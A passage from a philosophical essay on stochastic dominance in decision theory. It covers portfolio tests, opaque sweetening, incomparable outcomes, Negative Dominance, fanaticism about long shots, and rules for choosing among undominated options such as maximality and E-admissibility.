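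What a test can establish depends on its null hypothesis. Many tests take dominance as the null, so a failure to reject it may only mean that the record is too short to reveal a violation. A test can instead take non-dominance as the null. Rejecting that requires clear evidence that one option is better at every level, and there are too few observations at the extremes to provide it. Such a test can therefore show that one curve lies below the other over a middle range of returns, but it can't settle the comparison in the left tail, where most of the trouble arises.

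### Dominated stocks worth holding

Choosing one rescue rules out the other, but an investor can hold two stocks at once, so dominance between single stocks is a poor reason to discard one. Suppose sun and rain are equally likely. A share in an ice-cream company pays 4 in sun and nothing in rain, and a share in an umbrella company pays 3 in rain and nothing in sun. The ice-cream share dominates the umbrella share, since each has an even chance of paying nothing and the ice-cream share pays more otherwise. But half a share of each pays 2 in sun and 1.5 in rain, and many investors would prefer that to the ice-cream share alone. The umbrella share is worth having because it pays when the ice-cream share does not, but dominance depends only on each share's own payoffs and their probabilities.

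*Stochastic Dominance over Correlated Prospects* (1986) points out that examining every possible mixture is often impractical. Post (2001), in *Testing for Stochastic Dominance with Diversification Possibilities*, suggests that this difficulty helps explain why dominance has not spread further in finance. His solution is to search for a risk-averse investor who would choose the portfolio in question. Sort the past periods from the portfolio's worst return to its best, and let $r_t$ be its return in period $t$ and $x_{it}$ the return of asset $i$. The portfolio is efficient by the second-order test if there are numbers $\beta_1 \ge \beta_2 \ge \dots \ge \beta_T = 1$ such that

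$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \beta_t\,(r_t - x_{it}) \ge 0 \quad\text{for every asset } i.$$

Each $\beta_t$ is the investor's marginal utility in period $t$, and risk aversion means it cannot rise as returns improve. The inequality requires that this investor gain nothing by moving money from the portfolio into any single asset. Finding the $\beta_t$ values is a linear programming problem that ordinary software can solve for hundreds of assets.

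For the half-and-half portfolio, rain is the worse period. Comparing the portfolio with the ice-cream share requires $1.5\beta_1 - 2 \ge 0$, and comparing it with the umbrella share requires $2 - 1.5\beta_1 \ge 0$. Both hold when $\beta_1$ is 4/3, so an investor who values an extra dollar in rain a third more than one in sun would choose this portfolio. The umbrella share alone fails the test, which means no risk-averse investor would put all their money in it.

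Post's method assumes that investors are risk-averse, and he notes that a first-order version would be harder to construct. Even at second order, the method does not rank the efficient portfolios, so choosing among them takes more information about the investor. Post (2015) applied a later test to standard stock-return data and accepted that the market portfolio is efficient, but rejected the further hypothesis that all investors could do equally well by combining the same two funds.

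### An undominated lottery that no utility function puts first

Even when an agent must choose a single option, pairwise comparison can eliminate too few options. Lottery B gives 1 for certain. Lottery C gives 0 or 2 with equal probability. Lottery A gives 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 0.30, 0.45 and 0.25.

| Chance of | A | B | C | Fair coin toss between B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at least 1 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
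| at least 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

B does not dominate A, because it offers no chance of 2. C does not dominate A either, because it is less likely to give at least 1. A is therefore undominated. Now give 0 a utility of 0, 2 a utility of 1, and 1 some utility $v$ in between. The expected utilities are

$$A: 0.25 + 0.45v, \qquad B: v, \qquad C: 0.5.$$

B beats A whenever $v$ is above 5/11, or about 0.45, and C beats A whenever $v$ is below 5/9, or about 0.56. Every possible value of $v$ meets at least one of these conditions, so all agents who maximise expected utility would reject A, though they would disagree about what to choose instead.

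The last column of the table shows why. Tossing a fair coin to decide between B and C produces a lottery that dominates A, so every increasing utility function ranks the toss above A. The toss's expected utility is the average of B's and C's, so each such function must also rank B or C above A. In 1974, Peter Fishburn generalized this into a test called convex stochastic dominance, which removes an option if some random mixture of the others dominates it. According to Post, the test identifies exactly the options that no agent in the relevant class would choose. *On determination of stochastic dominance optimal sets* (Bawa and colleagues, 1985) supplies algorithms for it. The coin toss differs from a portfolio of half B and half C, which would pay 0.5 or 1.5 and does not dominate A because it is less likely to reach 1.

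In *Improving the Efficiency of Stochastic Dominance Techniques Using Convex Set Stochastic Dominance*, Cochran, Robison and Lodwick (1985) ranked strategies for controlling farm pests. The convex test cut the efficient set left by pairwise tests by almost 60 percent, without any further assumption about the farmers' preferences. More than half of the strategies that had survived the pairwise tests were therefore ones that no farmer in the group would have ranked first. Counting the survivors of pairwise tests can greatly exaggerate how much people could reasonably disagree about a choice.

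Lottery A also shows that the sufficiency claim is more permissive than expected utility theory even in a single choice, once there are three options. If only A, B and C are available, the claim permits A. If the agent can also toss a coin to choose between B and C, that fourth option dominates A, so the claim forbids A. It may seem odd that whether A is permitted depends on whether the agent can toss a coin.

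But choosing A can make sense when the coin toss isn't available. In rank-dependent utility theory, an agent can give extra weight to some probabilities. Suppose the agent replaces the chance of reaching each level with its square root and sets $v$ at 0.7. A is then worth 0.736, C 0.707 and B 0.70, so the agent prefers A to both. The agent would take the toss if it were available, because it is worth 0.756. Someone who wants to forbid A in every case has to defend the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which this agent violates, as well as the principle against choosing dominated options.

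## Whether undominated options are equal or incomparable

Dominance can permit two options that are not equally good, so the fact that it permits both rescues does not show that the agent may as well toss a coin. Suppose the smaller rescue would save eleven people instead of ten, still with probability 0.51. This improved version dominates the old one, because both have the same chance of saving at least ten people and only the improved version can save an eleventh. But dominance still does not rank it against the larger rescue, because the improved version is one percentage point more likely to save anyone, and only the larger rescue can save twelve or more.

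Suppose unranked options are always equally good, meaning each is at least as good as the other. Let $S$ be the old version of the smaller rescue, $S^+$ the improved version, and $L$ the larger rescue, and let $\succeq$ mean "at least as good as".

1. $S$ and $L$ are unranked, so $S \succeq L$.
2. $L$ and $S^+$ are unranked, so $L \succeq S^+$.
3. If $\succeq$ is transitive, it follows that $S \succeq S^+$.
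4. But $S^+$ dominates $S$ and is therefore better, so $S$ is not at least as good as $S^+$.

Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other. Anyone who keeps transitivity has to accept that some unranked options are not equally good.

Two undominated options can still be equally good. If saving a thousand people has exactly 1.02 times the utility of saving ten for an agent, the agent is indifferent between the original rescues and prefers the improved version to both. But dominance does not rank the larger rescue against any version of the smaller one that saves between 10 and 999 people, and at most one of those 990 versions can be exactly as good as the larger rescue.

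### Four readings of the gap

One explanation is that several complete rankings are acceptable and nothing settles which is correct. The philosopher John Broome understands hard comparisons this way. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, mention a version for lotteries, in which the ranking includes only the comparisons on which a range of reasonable risk attitudes agree. If every increasing utility function counts as reasonable, the result is first-order dominance. Adding an eleventh person to the smaller rescue improves it on every ranking, but reverses its comparison with the larger rescue only on rankings where the two were nearly tied. The other rankings continue to disagree. If an agent chooses the smaller rescue on Monday and the larger on Tuesday, in identical circumstances, one of the choices is a mistake according to every ranking without a tie, but nothing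 settles which one.

Ruth Chang holds that two things can be *on a par*, a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equally good. Parity is not transitive, so the larger rescue can be on a par with both versions of the smaller one even though one version is better than the other. A small improvement to one of two options can leave them on a par. The agent who switches between Monday and Tuesday makes no mistake on either day, since neither rescue is better.

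The agent may instead have a complete ranking without knowing what it is. The improvement then gives them some reason to think they prefer the smaller rescue, and enough reflection would tell them whether they do. Unless they are indifferent, switching between the options means that one of their choices goes against their preference, and there is a fact about which one. In *Hard Choices Made Harder*, Ryan Doody distinguishes ambivalence from any belief about which option is better. Ambivalence in his sense is a matter of desire, so an ambivalent person may have nothing left to find out.

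Tarsney claims less than any of this when he calls certain long shots rationally optional. On this reading, if the smaller rescue is improved, both it and the larger rescue are still permitted, whatever the agent prefers. The agent can also switch freely, even from the improved smaller rescue to the larger one and then to the original smaller one, which can leave the agent open to exploitation.

According to *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, if improving a permissible option leaves the same options permissible, the agent must have a preferential gap between them. This test works when options are permissible because of the agent's own preferences, but not for the sufficiency claim, which permits both rescues even to an agent who firmly prefers the larger one.

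For the rescues, bare permission is the easiest reading to defend. Even if the smaller rescue were improved so that it would save 999 people, dominance would not rank it against the larger rescue, because only the larger one can save the thousandth person. Yet hardly anyone would find this choice difficult, because giving up one person in a thousand adds a percentage point to the probability that nearly everyone survives. It would be strange to call these options on a par, or to say that the agent does not know which they prefer. The indeterminacy reading has the same problem unless it excludes some increasing utility functions as unreasonable, which requires the kind of limit on risk attitudes proposed by Meyer and by Leshno and Levy.

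### Hare's opaque sweetening

Dominance is more controversial when the agent's preferences have gaps between outcomes as well as between lotteries. The earlier example with $a^+$ and $b^+$ comes from Caspar Hare's puzzle of *opaque sweetening*, in which the same coin toss decides the prize in both lotteries, and each improved prize comes up on the opposite side of the coin from its original.

Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, give an example in which a fair coin decides whether someone becomes a lawyer, which pays better, or a poet, which is more fulfilling. The person has a preferential gap between the two careers, meaning that they neither prefer one to the other nor are indifferent between them. Adding a dollar to either salary does not change this.

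| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ticket | Lawyer | Poet |
| Sweetened ticket | Poet + $1 | Lawyer + $1 |
| Swapped plain ticket | Poet | Lawyer |

If the coin lands heads, the sweetened ticket makes its holder a poet with an extra dollar, which they do not prefer to being a lawyer. If it lands tails, they become a lawyer with an extra dollar, which they do not prefer to being a poet. So they know in advance that they will not prefer the sweetened ticket's outcome to the plain ticket's.

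The sweetened ticket nevertheless dominates the plain one, because it offers the same chance of each career plus a dollar. The reasoning is the same as for the Heads and Tails tickets. The sweetened ticket is better than the swapped ticket whichever way the coin lands, and the swapped ticket is the same lottery as the plain one. If the agent is therefore indifferent between the swapped and plain tickets, transitivity requires them to prefer the sweetened ticket to the plain one.

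Ralf Bader argues in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) that agents should follow dominance here even though some of the outcomes are incomparable. Miriam Schoenfield disagrees, as do Adam Bales, Daniel Cohen and Toby Handfield. They hold that an agent need not prefer an option that is certain not to turn out better, and need not be indifferent between the plain and the swapped ticket even though the chances are identical.

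One argument for this view is that the agent should defer to the preferences they will have after the toss, when they will know everything relevant. They will not prefer the sweetened ticket's prize then, so they need not prefer the ticket now. Francis and Gustafsson reply that this kind of deference gives the wrong answer in other cases. Suppose one ticket pays a good prize on heads and a slightly worse one on tails, and another pays the same prizes the other way round. The agent knows that they will not be indifferent between the results after the toss, but they should be indifferent between the tickets now.

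A defender could restrict deference to cases where the informed agent would have the same attitude whichever way the coin lands. This excludes the counterexample, where the informed agent prefers one ticket after heads and the other after tails. It still covers opaque sweetening, where the informed agent would have a preferential gap either way.

But the gap has opposite causes on the two sides of the coin. On heads the sweetened ticket is better for fulfilment and worse for pay, and on tails it is the reverse. Francis and Gustafsson point out that, before the toss, the differences in fulfilment cancel out, and so do the differences in pay, apart from the extra dollar. This also answers a second argument for the opposing view, which is that a choice should serve our preferences over final outcomes, and the sweetened ticket cannot lead to an outcome we prefer. The agent cares about final outcomes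 because of the pay and fulfilment they contain, and in those terms the sweetened ticket has better prospects.

A stronger rule requires the agent to prefer one ticket to another if the first turns out better in some state and worse in none. Bader tried to show that this rule produces cycles. Francis and Gustafsson found that his published example does not produce a cycle, and they supplied one that does. In their example, the three states are equally likely, and the agent prefers $A^+$ to $A$ but has a preferential gap between each of them and $B$.

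| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ticket | $A^+$ | $B$ | $A$ |
| Second ticket | $A$ | $A^+$ | $B$ |
| Third ticket | $B$ | $A$ | $A^+$ |

The first ticket is better than the second in state 1 and no worse in the other states. In the same way, the second is better than the third and the third is better than the first, even though all three are the same lottery. Someone can avoid the cycle by claiming only that the agent need not prefer the sweetened ticket. Francis and Gustafsson think if the appeal to final outcomes supported either rule, it would support the stronger one just as well.

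Their positive argument uses the *sure-thing principle*, according to which agents comparing two options should ignore states in which both give the same result. Suppose an agent has a gap between an apple and an orange but prefers either to poison. If a fair coin decides whether the agent gets the apple or the poison, the agent shouldn't care which side brings which. The same is true of the orange and the poison. Now suppose three equally likely states give the following prizes.

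| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | apple | orange | poison |
| After one swap | poison | orange | apple |
| After two swaps | orange | poison | apple |
| After three swaps | orange | apple | poison |

Each swap exchanges poison with a fruit, so the agent is indifferent between each row and the next, and by transitivity between the first and the last. Those two rows differ only in which state brings the apple and which brings the orange, so the agent must be indifferent about that. The argument for the sweetened ticket depends on this indifference.

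The argument is persuasive because it assumes indifference only where the prizes are fully comparable. But it relies on the sure-thing principle, which some defenders of risk aversion reject. Giving up transitivity instead also has a drawback. In *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* (2019), Doody argues that the idea behind the opposing view conflicts with transitivity, and that exploitation is a more serious threat to agents with intransitive preferences than to agents with gaps in their preferences.

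### Russell's correction

Dominance also needs a better definition when some outcomes are incomparable. Russell, in *Fixing Stochastic Dominance*, gives the example of Inga, who wants to write in a café with good coffee and a relaxed atmosphere. She considers neither better than the other, and prefers both to either alone. The Percolator provides both whenever it is open, but a third of the time she finds it closed and loses most of a day's writing. Quixote's provides both, only the coffee, or only the atmosphere, each a third of the time.

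The usual definition compares options one outcome at a time, by their chances of doing at least as well as that outcome. The Percolator has a 2/3 chance of providing both coffee and the atmosphere, against 1/3 for Quixote's. Each café has a 2/3 chance of providing coffee, with or without the atmosphere, and a 2/3 chance of providing the atmosphere, with or without coffee. Each is certain to do at least as well as providing neither. The Percolator therefore dominates, although it is the only café where Inga risks getting nothing. If a lost day is bad enough, she should clearly go to Quixote's.

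The definition overlooks the chance of getting at least one of the two things, which is 2/3 at the Percolator and 1 at Quixote's. No single outcome corresponds to that standard. Russell therefore replaces single outcomes with *upward-closed* sets, which contain every outcome at least as good as any outcome already in them. One lottery dominates another, in the weak sense that allows ties, if

$$P(U) \ge Q(U) \quad\text{for every upward-closed set } U.$$

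Neither café now dominates the other. The correction doesn't affect the rescues, because numbers of survivors form a single scale. Hare's sweetened lottery also still dominates. Any upward-closed set that contains an unsweetened prize also contains its sweetened version, so the sweetened lottery is always at least as likely to give a prize in the set.

### Negative Dominance

Some philosophers who accept dominance in opaque sweetening cases are drawn to a weaker version of Schoenfield's idea. In *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, Lederman (2023) proposes a principle he calls Negative Dominance: one lottery is better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than at least one of the other's. This allows a preference for the sweetened ticket, because being a lawyer with an extra dollar is better than being a lawyer without it, even though those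 two prizes never occur on the same side of the coin. Lederman proves that the principle is consistent with stochastic dominance.

Negative Dominance conflicts with some of what people say about gaps in preferences. In Lederman's example, a consumer would like more apples and more oranges but has no settled rate for trading them. They don't prefer either of two trades to keeping what they have: giving up two oranges for four apples, or giving up two apples for four oranges. A coin toss between the trades gives them one extra apple and one extra orange on average, so we might expect a risk-neutral consumer to want it. Negative Dominance forbids this preference, because neither trade is better than keeping what they have.

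Lederman shows that Negative Dominance also conflicts with independence when there are enough incomparable outcomes. Independence is the axiom that mixing two lotteries with the same third one leaves their ranking unchanged. The usual models of indeterminacy, which use a set of utility functions and rank one option above another only if all the functions agree, satisfy independence. So someone who treats gaps in the ranking of outcomes as this kind of indeterminacy has a reason to reject Negative Dominance.

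### Sharing the sugar

Tarsney and colleagues use Negative Dominance to argue that no lives are incomparable. Suppose that an artist's life and a banker's life are incomparable, and would remain so if the artist earned slightly more. A coin toss determines how things go for two people, Ann and Ben.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First lottery | Ann an artist, Ben a banker | Ann a banker, Ben an artist |
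| Second lottery | Both artists, each with a raise | Both bankers |

The first lottery gives Ann and Ben each an even chance of either life, and the second is the same except that the artist's life comes with a raise. Tarsney and colleagues' principle of Personal Good applies when two lotteries give everyone the same chance of existing. If one of them gives somebody a dominating lottery over lives and nobody else worse chances, it is better overall. The second lottery is therefore better. The principle is a weak extension of Pareto to risky choices. Pareto is the rule that an outcome is better if it is better for someone and at least as good for everyone.

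An outcome with one artist and one banker differs from an outcome with two bankers in only one person's life, and the two lives that person might lead are incomparable. Tarsney and colleagues infer that the two outcomes are incomparable as well. The same holds for one artist and one banker compared with two artists, and a small raise does not change that. So no outcome of the second lottery is better than any outcome of the first, and by Negative Dominance the second lottery is not better. Together the two principles rule out incomparable lives.

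Tarsney and colleagues point out that cycles arise if we call one outcome better than another whenever it is better for someone and worse for no one. The table of three tickets gives such a cycle if its columns stand for three people instead of three states. So this rule does not help to show that two artists with a raise are better than an artist and a banker.

One can reject Personal Good, but doing so does little to defend gaps in particular. Some egalitarians reject it because it depends only on each person's chances, not on inequality in the final result. But in the table above, the second lottery always leaves Ann and Ben equally well off. A deeper objection is that nobody benefits from how their life might have gone, so it is unclear whether a lottery can be good for anyone. Bader, who noticed the puzzle independently, would give up Personal Good.

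Francis and Gustafsson would give up Negative Dominance. They compare a job offer of $160,000 and 35 days of holiday with an even chance of $100,000 and 55 days or $200,000 and 5 days. Someone who values both money and holidays linearly would presumably prefer the first offer, since the gamble averages only $150,000 and 30 days. They could have this preference even if they have a gap between the first offer and each of the other packages. Negative Dominance forbids the preference because the principle takes into account only the overall ranking of the packages, not their pay and holidays separately.

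Tarsney and colleagues agree that rejecting Negative Dominance is the most natural response for someone committed to incomparability, especially if they understand it as indeterminacy. If the artist's life is at least as good as the banker's on a complete ranking, then two artists with a raise are better than one artist and one banker. If the artist's life is worse, two bankers are better. So on every complete ranking, some outcome of the second lottery is better than the outcomes of the first, though which outcome is better depends on the ranking. This satisfies a weaker version of Negative Dominance that requires a better outcome on each ranking, but not the same one on all of them.

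Parity provides no such explanation, because if two lives are on a par, it is settled that neither is better. Schoenfield and her allies have a bigger problem, since their view implies Negative Dominance.

The two principles also conflict when every outcome is comparable, if there are infinitely many outcomes. One of Tarsney and colleagues' examples compares two lotteries. In the first, each person who exists is twice as likely to have a good life as a bad one, yet the bad lives are certain to outnumber the good ones by one. The second swaps good and bad. Personal Good implies that the first lottery is better, but Negative Dominance rules this out for anyone who adds up welfare. At least one of the principles therefore has exceptions, which weakens the case for using both against incomparable lives.

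### Gaps that arise only between lotteries

This argument from Negative Dominance does not apply to the rescues, because their outcomes can all be ranked against one another. In such cases, the principle only forbids preferring a lottery whose best outcome is no better than the other lottery's worst. An agent can have a gap between the rescues without violating the principle.

Tarsney and colleagues have another result that does apply. Given a complete ranking of outcomes, they use Personal Good, stochastic dominance, transitivity and a form of impartiality to rank all lotteries with finitely many outcomes and rational probabilities. To adapt their method to the rescues, we can divide the possibilities into a hundred equally likely states. The smaller rescue saves ten people in 51 of them, and the larger saves a thousand people in 50. If only the number saved matters, we can suppose that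 different people are saved in each state. We then move all the survivors into a single state. Each person's chance of survival stays at one in a hundred, so by Personal Good, the new lottery is equally good. The larger rescue is now a one-in-a-hundred chance of saving 50,000 people, which stochastically dominates the smaller rescue's one-in-a-hundred chance of saving 510.

This amounts to ranking the options by the average number of people saved, as Harsanyi's theorem does, but without assuming expected utility theory. It has the same consequence for tiny probabilities. Saving one person for certain is as good as a $10^{-30}$ chance of saving $10^{30}$ people, which is worse than the same chance of saving $10^{52}$. An agent who refuses that last gamble has to reject one of the premises, and the obvious candidate is Personal Good. A 51 percent chance of saving ten people and a one percent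 chance of saving 510 can give everyone the same prospects, but a cautious rescuer has a reason to prefer the first.

Tarsney and colleagues accept that their case for ranking all lotteries is weaker than their case against incomparable lives. A revised version, *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, claims to rule out many, but not all, forms of incompleteness in moral rankings. The results are also about which lottery is morally better, while the sufficiency claim is about what a rational agent may choose. An investor who cares only about their own wealth can accept Personal Good and still find two funds incomparable.

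## Rules for picking among undominated options

An investor who finds two funds incomparable still has to put the money somewhere. The sufficiency claim permits either fund but gives no way to choose between them. Decision theorists have proposed many supplementary rules, mostly for a related problem in which the agent can measure the value of each outcome but has a set of probability functions instead of just one. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes 2007) compares six of these rules, and *How to Choose Among Choice Functions* (Bradley) checks a similar list against conditions that a sensible rule might have to meet. Most of the rules also work when the agent has one probability function and many utility functions, as an agent relying only on stochastic dominance does.

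### Seven rules and two rescues

The last column of the table shows whether adding an option that the agent does not choose can reverse the choice between the rescues.

| Rule | Choice between the rescues | Reversal by an unchosen option? |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise expected value | larger | no |
| Keep to one utility function | larger, unless lives after the tenth hardly count | no |
| Maximise the worst outcome | tie | no |
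| Minimise the largest regret | larger | yes |
| Keep the status quo | whichever is the default | no, if the default stays the same |
| Defer | neither yet | depends on the later choice |
| Randomise | either | no fixed choice, but the odds can change |

An agent who adopts one increasing utility function has a *completion* of stochastic dominance, a ranking that compares every pair of options and keeps every strict preference from stochastic dominance. Suppose the function is $u(n) = n/(n+1000)$, where $n$ is the number of lives saved, so utility rises towards 1 without reaching it. The larger rescue then has an expected utility of 0.25, and the smaller has about 0.005.

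Each rescue might save no one, so a rule that compares worst outcomes ranks them equally. It also ranks doing nothing equally with them, even though both rescues dominate it, so the rule is usable only after dominance has removed some options. In other cases the rule is extremely cautious. It ranks saving one life for certain above a 0.999 chance of saving a thousand.

Writers on sets of probabilities usually apply the rule to averages, ranking each option by its lowest expected utility across the set. With a set of utility functions, the result depends on an arbitrary choice of units, because rescaling a utility function doesn't change the preferences it represents. If saving no one has utility 0 and saving a thousand has utility 1, the larger rescue always has an expected utility of 0.50, while the smaller can be close to 0, so the rule picks the larger. If saving no one stays at 0 but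 saving ten has utility 1, the smaller rescue always has an expected utility of 0.51, while the larger can be barely above 0.50, so the rule picks the smaller.

Regret is the difference between what an agent gets and the best they could have got in the same state. One rule is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret. If the rescues succeed or fail independently, this rule favours the larger one, since the maximum regret is ten lives for choosing it and a thousand for choosing the smaller. The rule depends on which outcomes occur in the same state, which lotteries don't specify, so it can favour a stochastically dominated option. Suppose one plan saves 0, 10 or 20 people in three equally likely states, and another saves 11, 21 or 1 in the same states. The second plan dominates the first, but the rule favours the first because its maximum regret is 11 rather than 19.

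Keeping the status quo settles the choice only if one rescue is already under way. If the default is to do nothing, the agent should abandon it because it is dominated, but the rule gives no reason to prefer one rescue over the other.

Deferring a choice can leave the agent with worse options. Cailloux and Destercke mention a proposal by Danan and Ziegelmeyer to treat someone's willingness to pay a little to postpone a choice as a sign that they find the two options incomparable. Suppose waiting lowers each rescue's chance of success by one percentage point. The agent could later save ten people with probability 0.50 or a thousand with probability 0.49, but starting the larger rescue now, with probability 0.50, dominates both. Waiting makes sense only if the agent expects to learn something useful, such as which rescue would succeed.

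### When an unchosen option changes the choice

Bradley's condition of *contraction consistency*, also known as Sen's property alpha, requires that an option acceptable on a long menu stay acceptable on any shorter menu that still includes it. In his example of a violation, a diner picks chicken from a menu of fish, steak and chicken, then switches to steak on hearing that the fish has run out. Rules that choose by expected value, a single utility function or the worst outcome all satisfy the condition because they score each option without reference to the others.

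Minimising the largest regret does not. Suppose a third plan saves 2,000 people if the smaller rescue would succeed and the larger would fail, and causes 3,000 deaths otherwise. The table shows the regret for each choice.

| What would succeed | Smaller rescue | Larger rescue | Third plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rescues | 990 | 0 | 4,000 |
| Only the smaller | 1,990 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Only the larger | 1,000 | 0 | 4,000 |
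| Neither | 0 | 0 | 3,000 |

The largest regrets are now 1,990, 2,000 and 4,000, so the agent should choose the smaller rescue. Without the third plan, the agent should choose the larger one. The third plan is terrible, but removing dominated options first would not eliminate it, because no other option offers a chance of saving 2,000 people.

Picking at random has a milder version of the problem. An agent who gives every undominated option an equal chance takes the larger rescue half the time. If someone adds a plan to save nine people with probability 0.52, which is also undominated, the agent takes the larger rescue only a third of the time.

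Dominance on its own satisfies contraction consistency (Sen's property alpha) but violates his property beta. Beta requires that if two options are both acceptable, adding a third leaves both acceptable or neither. Adding a version of the smaller rescue that saves eleven people makes the original smaller rescue unacceptable but leaves the larger rescue acceptable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, alpha and beta together amount to choosing by a complete, transitive ranking, given suitable background assumptions. An agent whose ranking has real gaps therefore has to give up one of them. Bradley argues that giving up beta is no loss, because beta makes sense only when a single scale measures all the options.

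### Dominance first or expected value first

An agent can remove dominated options first and then apply another rule to the rest. Sempere instead applies the other rule first and keeps dominance as a backup. The order matters for rules based on regret or the worst outcome, because either rule alone may permit a dominated option. The order does not matter for expected value when the expected values are finite, because a dominating option then has the higher expected value.

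Sempere and Tarsney therefore disagree mostly about what an agent may do once dominance has ruled out every option it can, and less about order. Someone who starts with dominance can add a very cautious rule and choose the smaller rescue, or add no rule and choose either, whereas Sempere's proposal requires the larger rescue.

The backup is useful when averages are infinite, as in the St. Petersburg game. Sempere compares that game with one whose prizes are half as large, paying 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 4 with probability 1/8 and so on. The St. Petersburg game dominates the smaller one, whether the two games use the same coin tosses or separate ones.

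Some games have no average at all. In the Pasadena game, which Tarsney discusses, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. If that happens on toss $n$, the payoff is $2^n/n$, as a gain when $n$ is odd and a loss when it is even. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives

$$1 - \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 - \tfrac14 + \cdots,$$

a series whose sum depends on the order in which one adds the terms. Expected value therefore cannot rank this game against a version that pays one unit more in every case, but dominance favours the improved version. Dominance also works when outcomes have only ranks and no amounts, so that there is nothing to average.

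Some pairs remain unranked even with the backup, such as the Pasadena game and a guaranteed 100. Sempere points out another gap, which appears if the smallest prize in the undoubled game rises from 1 to 100. That game then has slightly more than an even chance of paying at least 100, against 1 in 64 for the doubled game, so the doubled game no longer dominates. Sempere would still choose the doubled game, and suggests ignoring a finite number of comparisons that go the other way if what they contribute is finite and the whole is infinite. But if the prize of 100 became a trillion, the agent would have to give up a better than even chance of a trillion for a game with less than one chance in 500 billion of paying that much.

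### The return of the long shots

Even with finite prizes, using expected value to settle every unranked pair removes the freedom that drew Tarsney to the sufficiency claim. A $10^{-30}$ chance of saving $10^{52}$ lives averages $10^{22}$ lives, so the agent must let one person die to take it. Tarsney quotes an argument of this kind from Nick Bostrom, who gives a future of $10^{52}$ lives only a one percent chance of being possible. Reducing the risk of human extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would then be worth $10^{30}$ lives on average. (Bostrom gives a lower figure, a hundred billion times a billion lives.)

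Maximising expected value requires choosing any chance of an infinite prize over a certain finite one. Suppose one option is worth 10 for certain and another is worth 9 with probability 0.99 and infinitely much with probability 0.01. Stochastic dominance permits either, but maximising expected value requires the second, even if the probability of the infinite prize were only $10^{-30}$. *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker 2024) describes the same problem for agents who are unsure which moral theory is true and maximise expected value across the theories.

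A bounded utility function avoids this. With $u(n) = n/(n+1000)$, saving one person for certain has a utility of about 0.001, while the chance at $10^{52}$ lives has an expected utility of about $10^{-30}$. The same function ranks the larger rescue above the smaller, and a thousand lives for certain above a one-in-a-hundred chance of 1,001. Tarsney would welcome both of these rankings, but he thinks the chance at $10^{52}$ lives should be optional, and this function rules it out. It also ranks saving a million people for certain above a 0.999 chance of saving a billion, which is hard to defend if every life counts equally. Replacing 1,000 with a larger number would only move such verdicts to higher stakes, and any choice of number has to be justified, as the tolerance for small violations did.

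### Best on some utility function

An agent who cannot settle on one utility function may still be able to narrow the options. Let $U$ be the set of functions the agent finds acceptable. *Maximality* permits an option $O$ if no rival beats it on every function in $U$, which means that

$$\text{for every rival } P \text{ there is some } u \in U \text{ with } E[u(O)] \ge E[u(P)].$$

*E-admissibility* permits $O$ only if one function ranks it at least as high as all its rivals together:

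$$\text{there is some } u \in U \text{ with } E[u(O)] \ge E[u(P)] \text{ for every rival } P.$$

If $U$ contains every increasing function, maximality is the same as being undominated, at least when expected utilities are finite. A forum post, *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?*, tentatively traces maximality to Amartya Sen's 1970 work. Isaac Levi proposed E-admissibility in 1974. His *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best* stresses that choosing does not always mean comparing options two at a time.

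With only two options, the definitions agree, and both permit either rescue. They differ on the earlier lottery A, which gives 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.30, 0.45 and 0.25, when the alternatives are a guaranteed 1 and an even chance of 0 or 2. Neither alternative dominates A, so A is maximal. But every increasing utility function ranks at least one of them above A, so A is not E-admissible.

Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues give a similar case with uncertain probabilities in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*. One bet pays 1 if an event happens, a second pays 1 if it does not, and a third pays 0.4 regardless. The agent knows only that the event's probability is between 0.25 and 0.75. E-admissibility forbids the third bet because one of the first two always has an expected value of at least 0.5. But both cautious rules recommend the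 third bet. Its lowest possible expected value is 0.4, against 0.25 for each of the others, and it falls short of the best available expected value by at most 0.35, while each of the others can fall short by 0.5.

Whether that is a fault depends on why the agent has a set of functions. An agent who thinks one of the functions is correct, but doesn't know which, can be sure that A is not the best choice. They may still want A as a hedge, just as someone unsure of the weather packs clothes that are ideal for neither sun nor snow. If the agent's preferences simply have gaps, none of the functions is the correct one, and the objection to A is weaker.

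Bradley prefers maximality. He objects that E-admissibility can permit an option in each of two pairwise choices but forbid it when all three options are available, as it does with A. This objection is not very damaging. A has higher expected utility than the guaranteed 1 only on utility functions that give an outcome of 1 a fairly low utility, and higher expected utility than the even chance of 0 or 2 only on functions that give an outcome of 1 a fairly high utility. No single function does both, so there is no reason to expect A to be permissible among all three options just because it is permissible in each pair.

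His objection to Levi's full procedure is stronger. Levi used the worst-case average to choose among E-admissible options, and under this procedure, adding an option that the agent does not choose can reverse the choice between the others. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, and an agent can have £10 on heads and nothing on tails, or £3 either way. Both are E-admissible, and the agent takes the £3 because its worst case is better. Now add a bet that loses £1 on heads and wins £8 on tails. Whatever the bias, one of the two bets has a higher average than £3, so the £3 is no longer E-admissible, and the agent takes the £10 bet because its worst case is better than the new bet's. If the agent applies maximality first instead, the £3 stays in the running and is chosen both times.

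Schervish and colleagues restate a result of Peter Walley's that the two definitions agree in many cases. They permit the same options if the agent can randomise among the options in any proportions and the set of probabilities is convex and includes its boundary. Randomising also rules out A, as the test of convex dominance showed.

### Tossing a coin between undominated options

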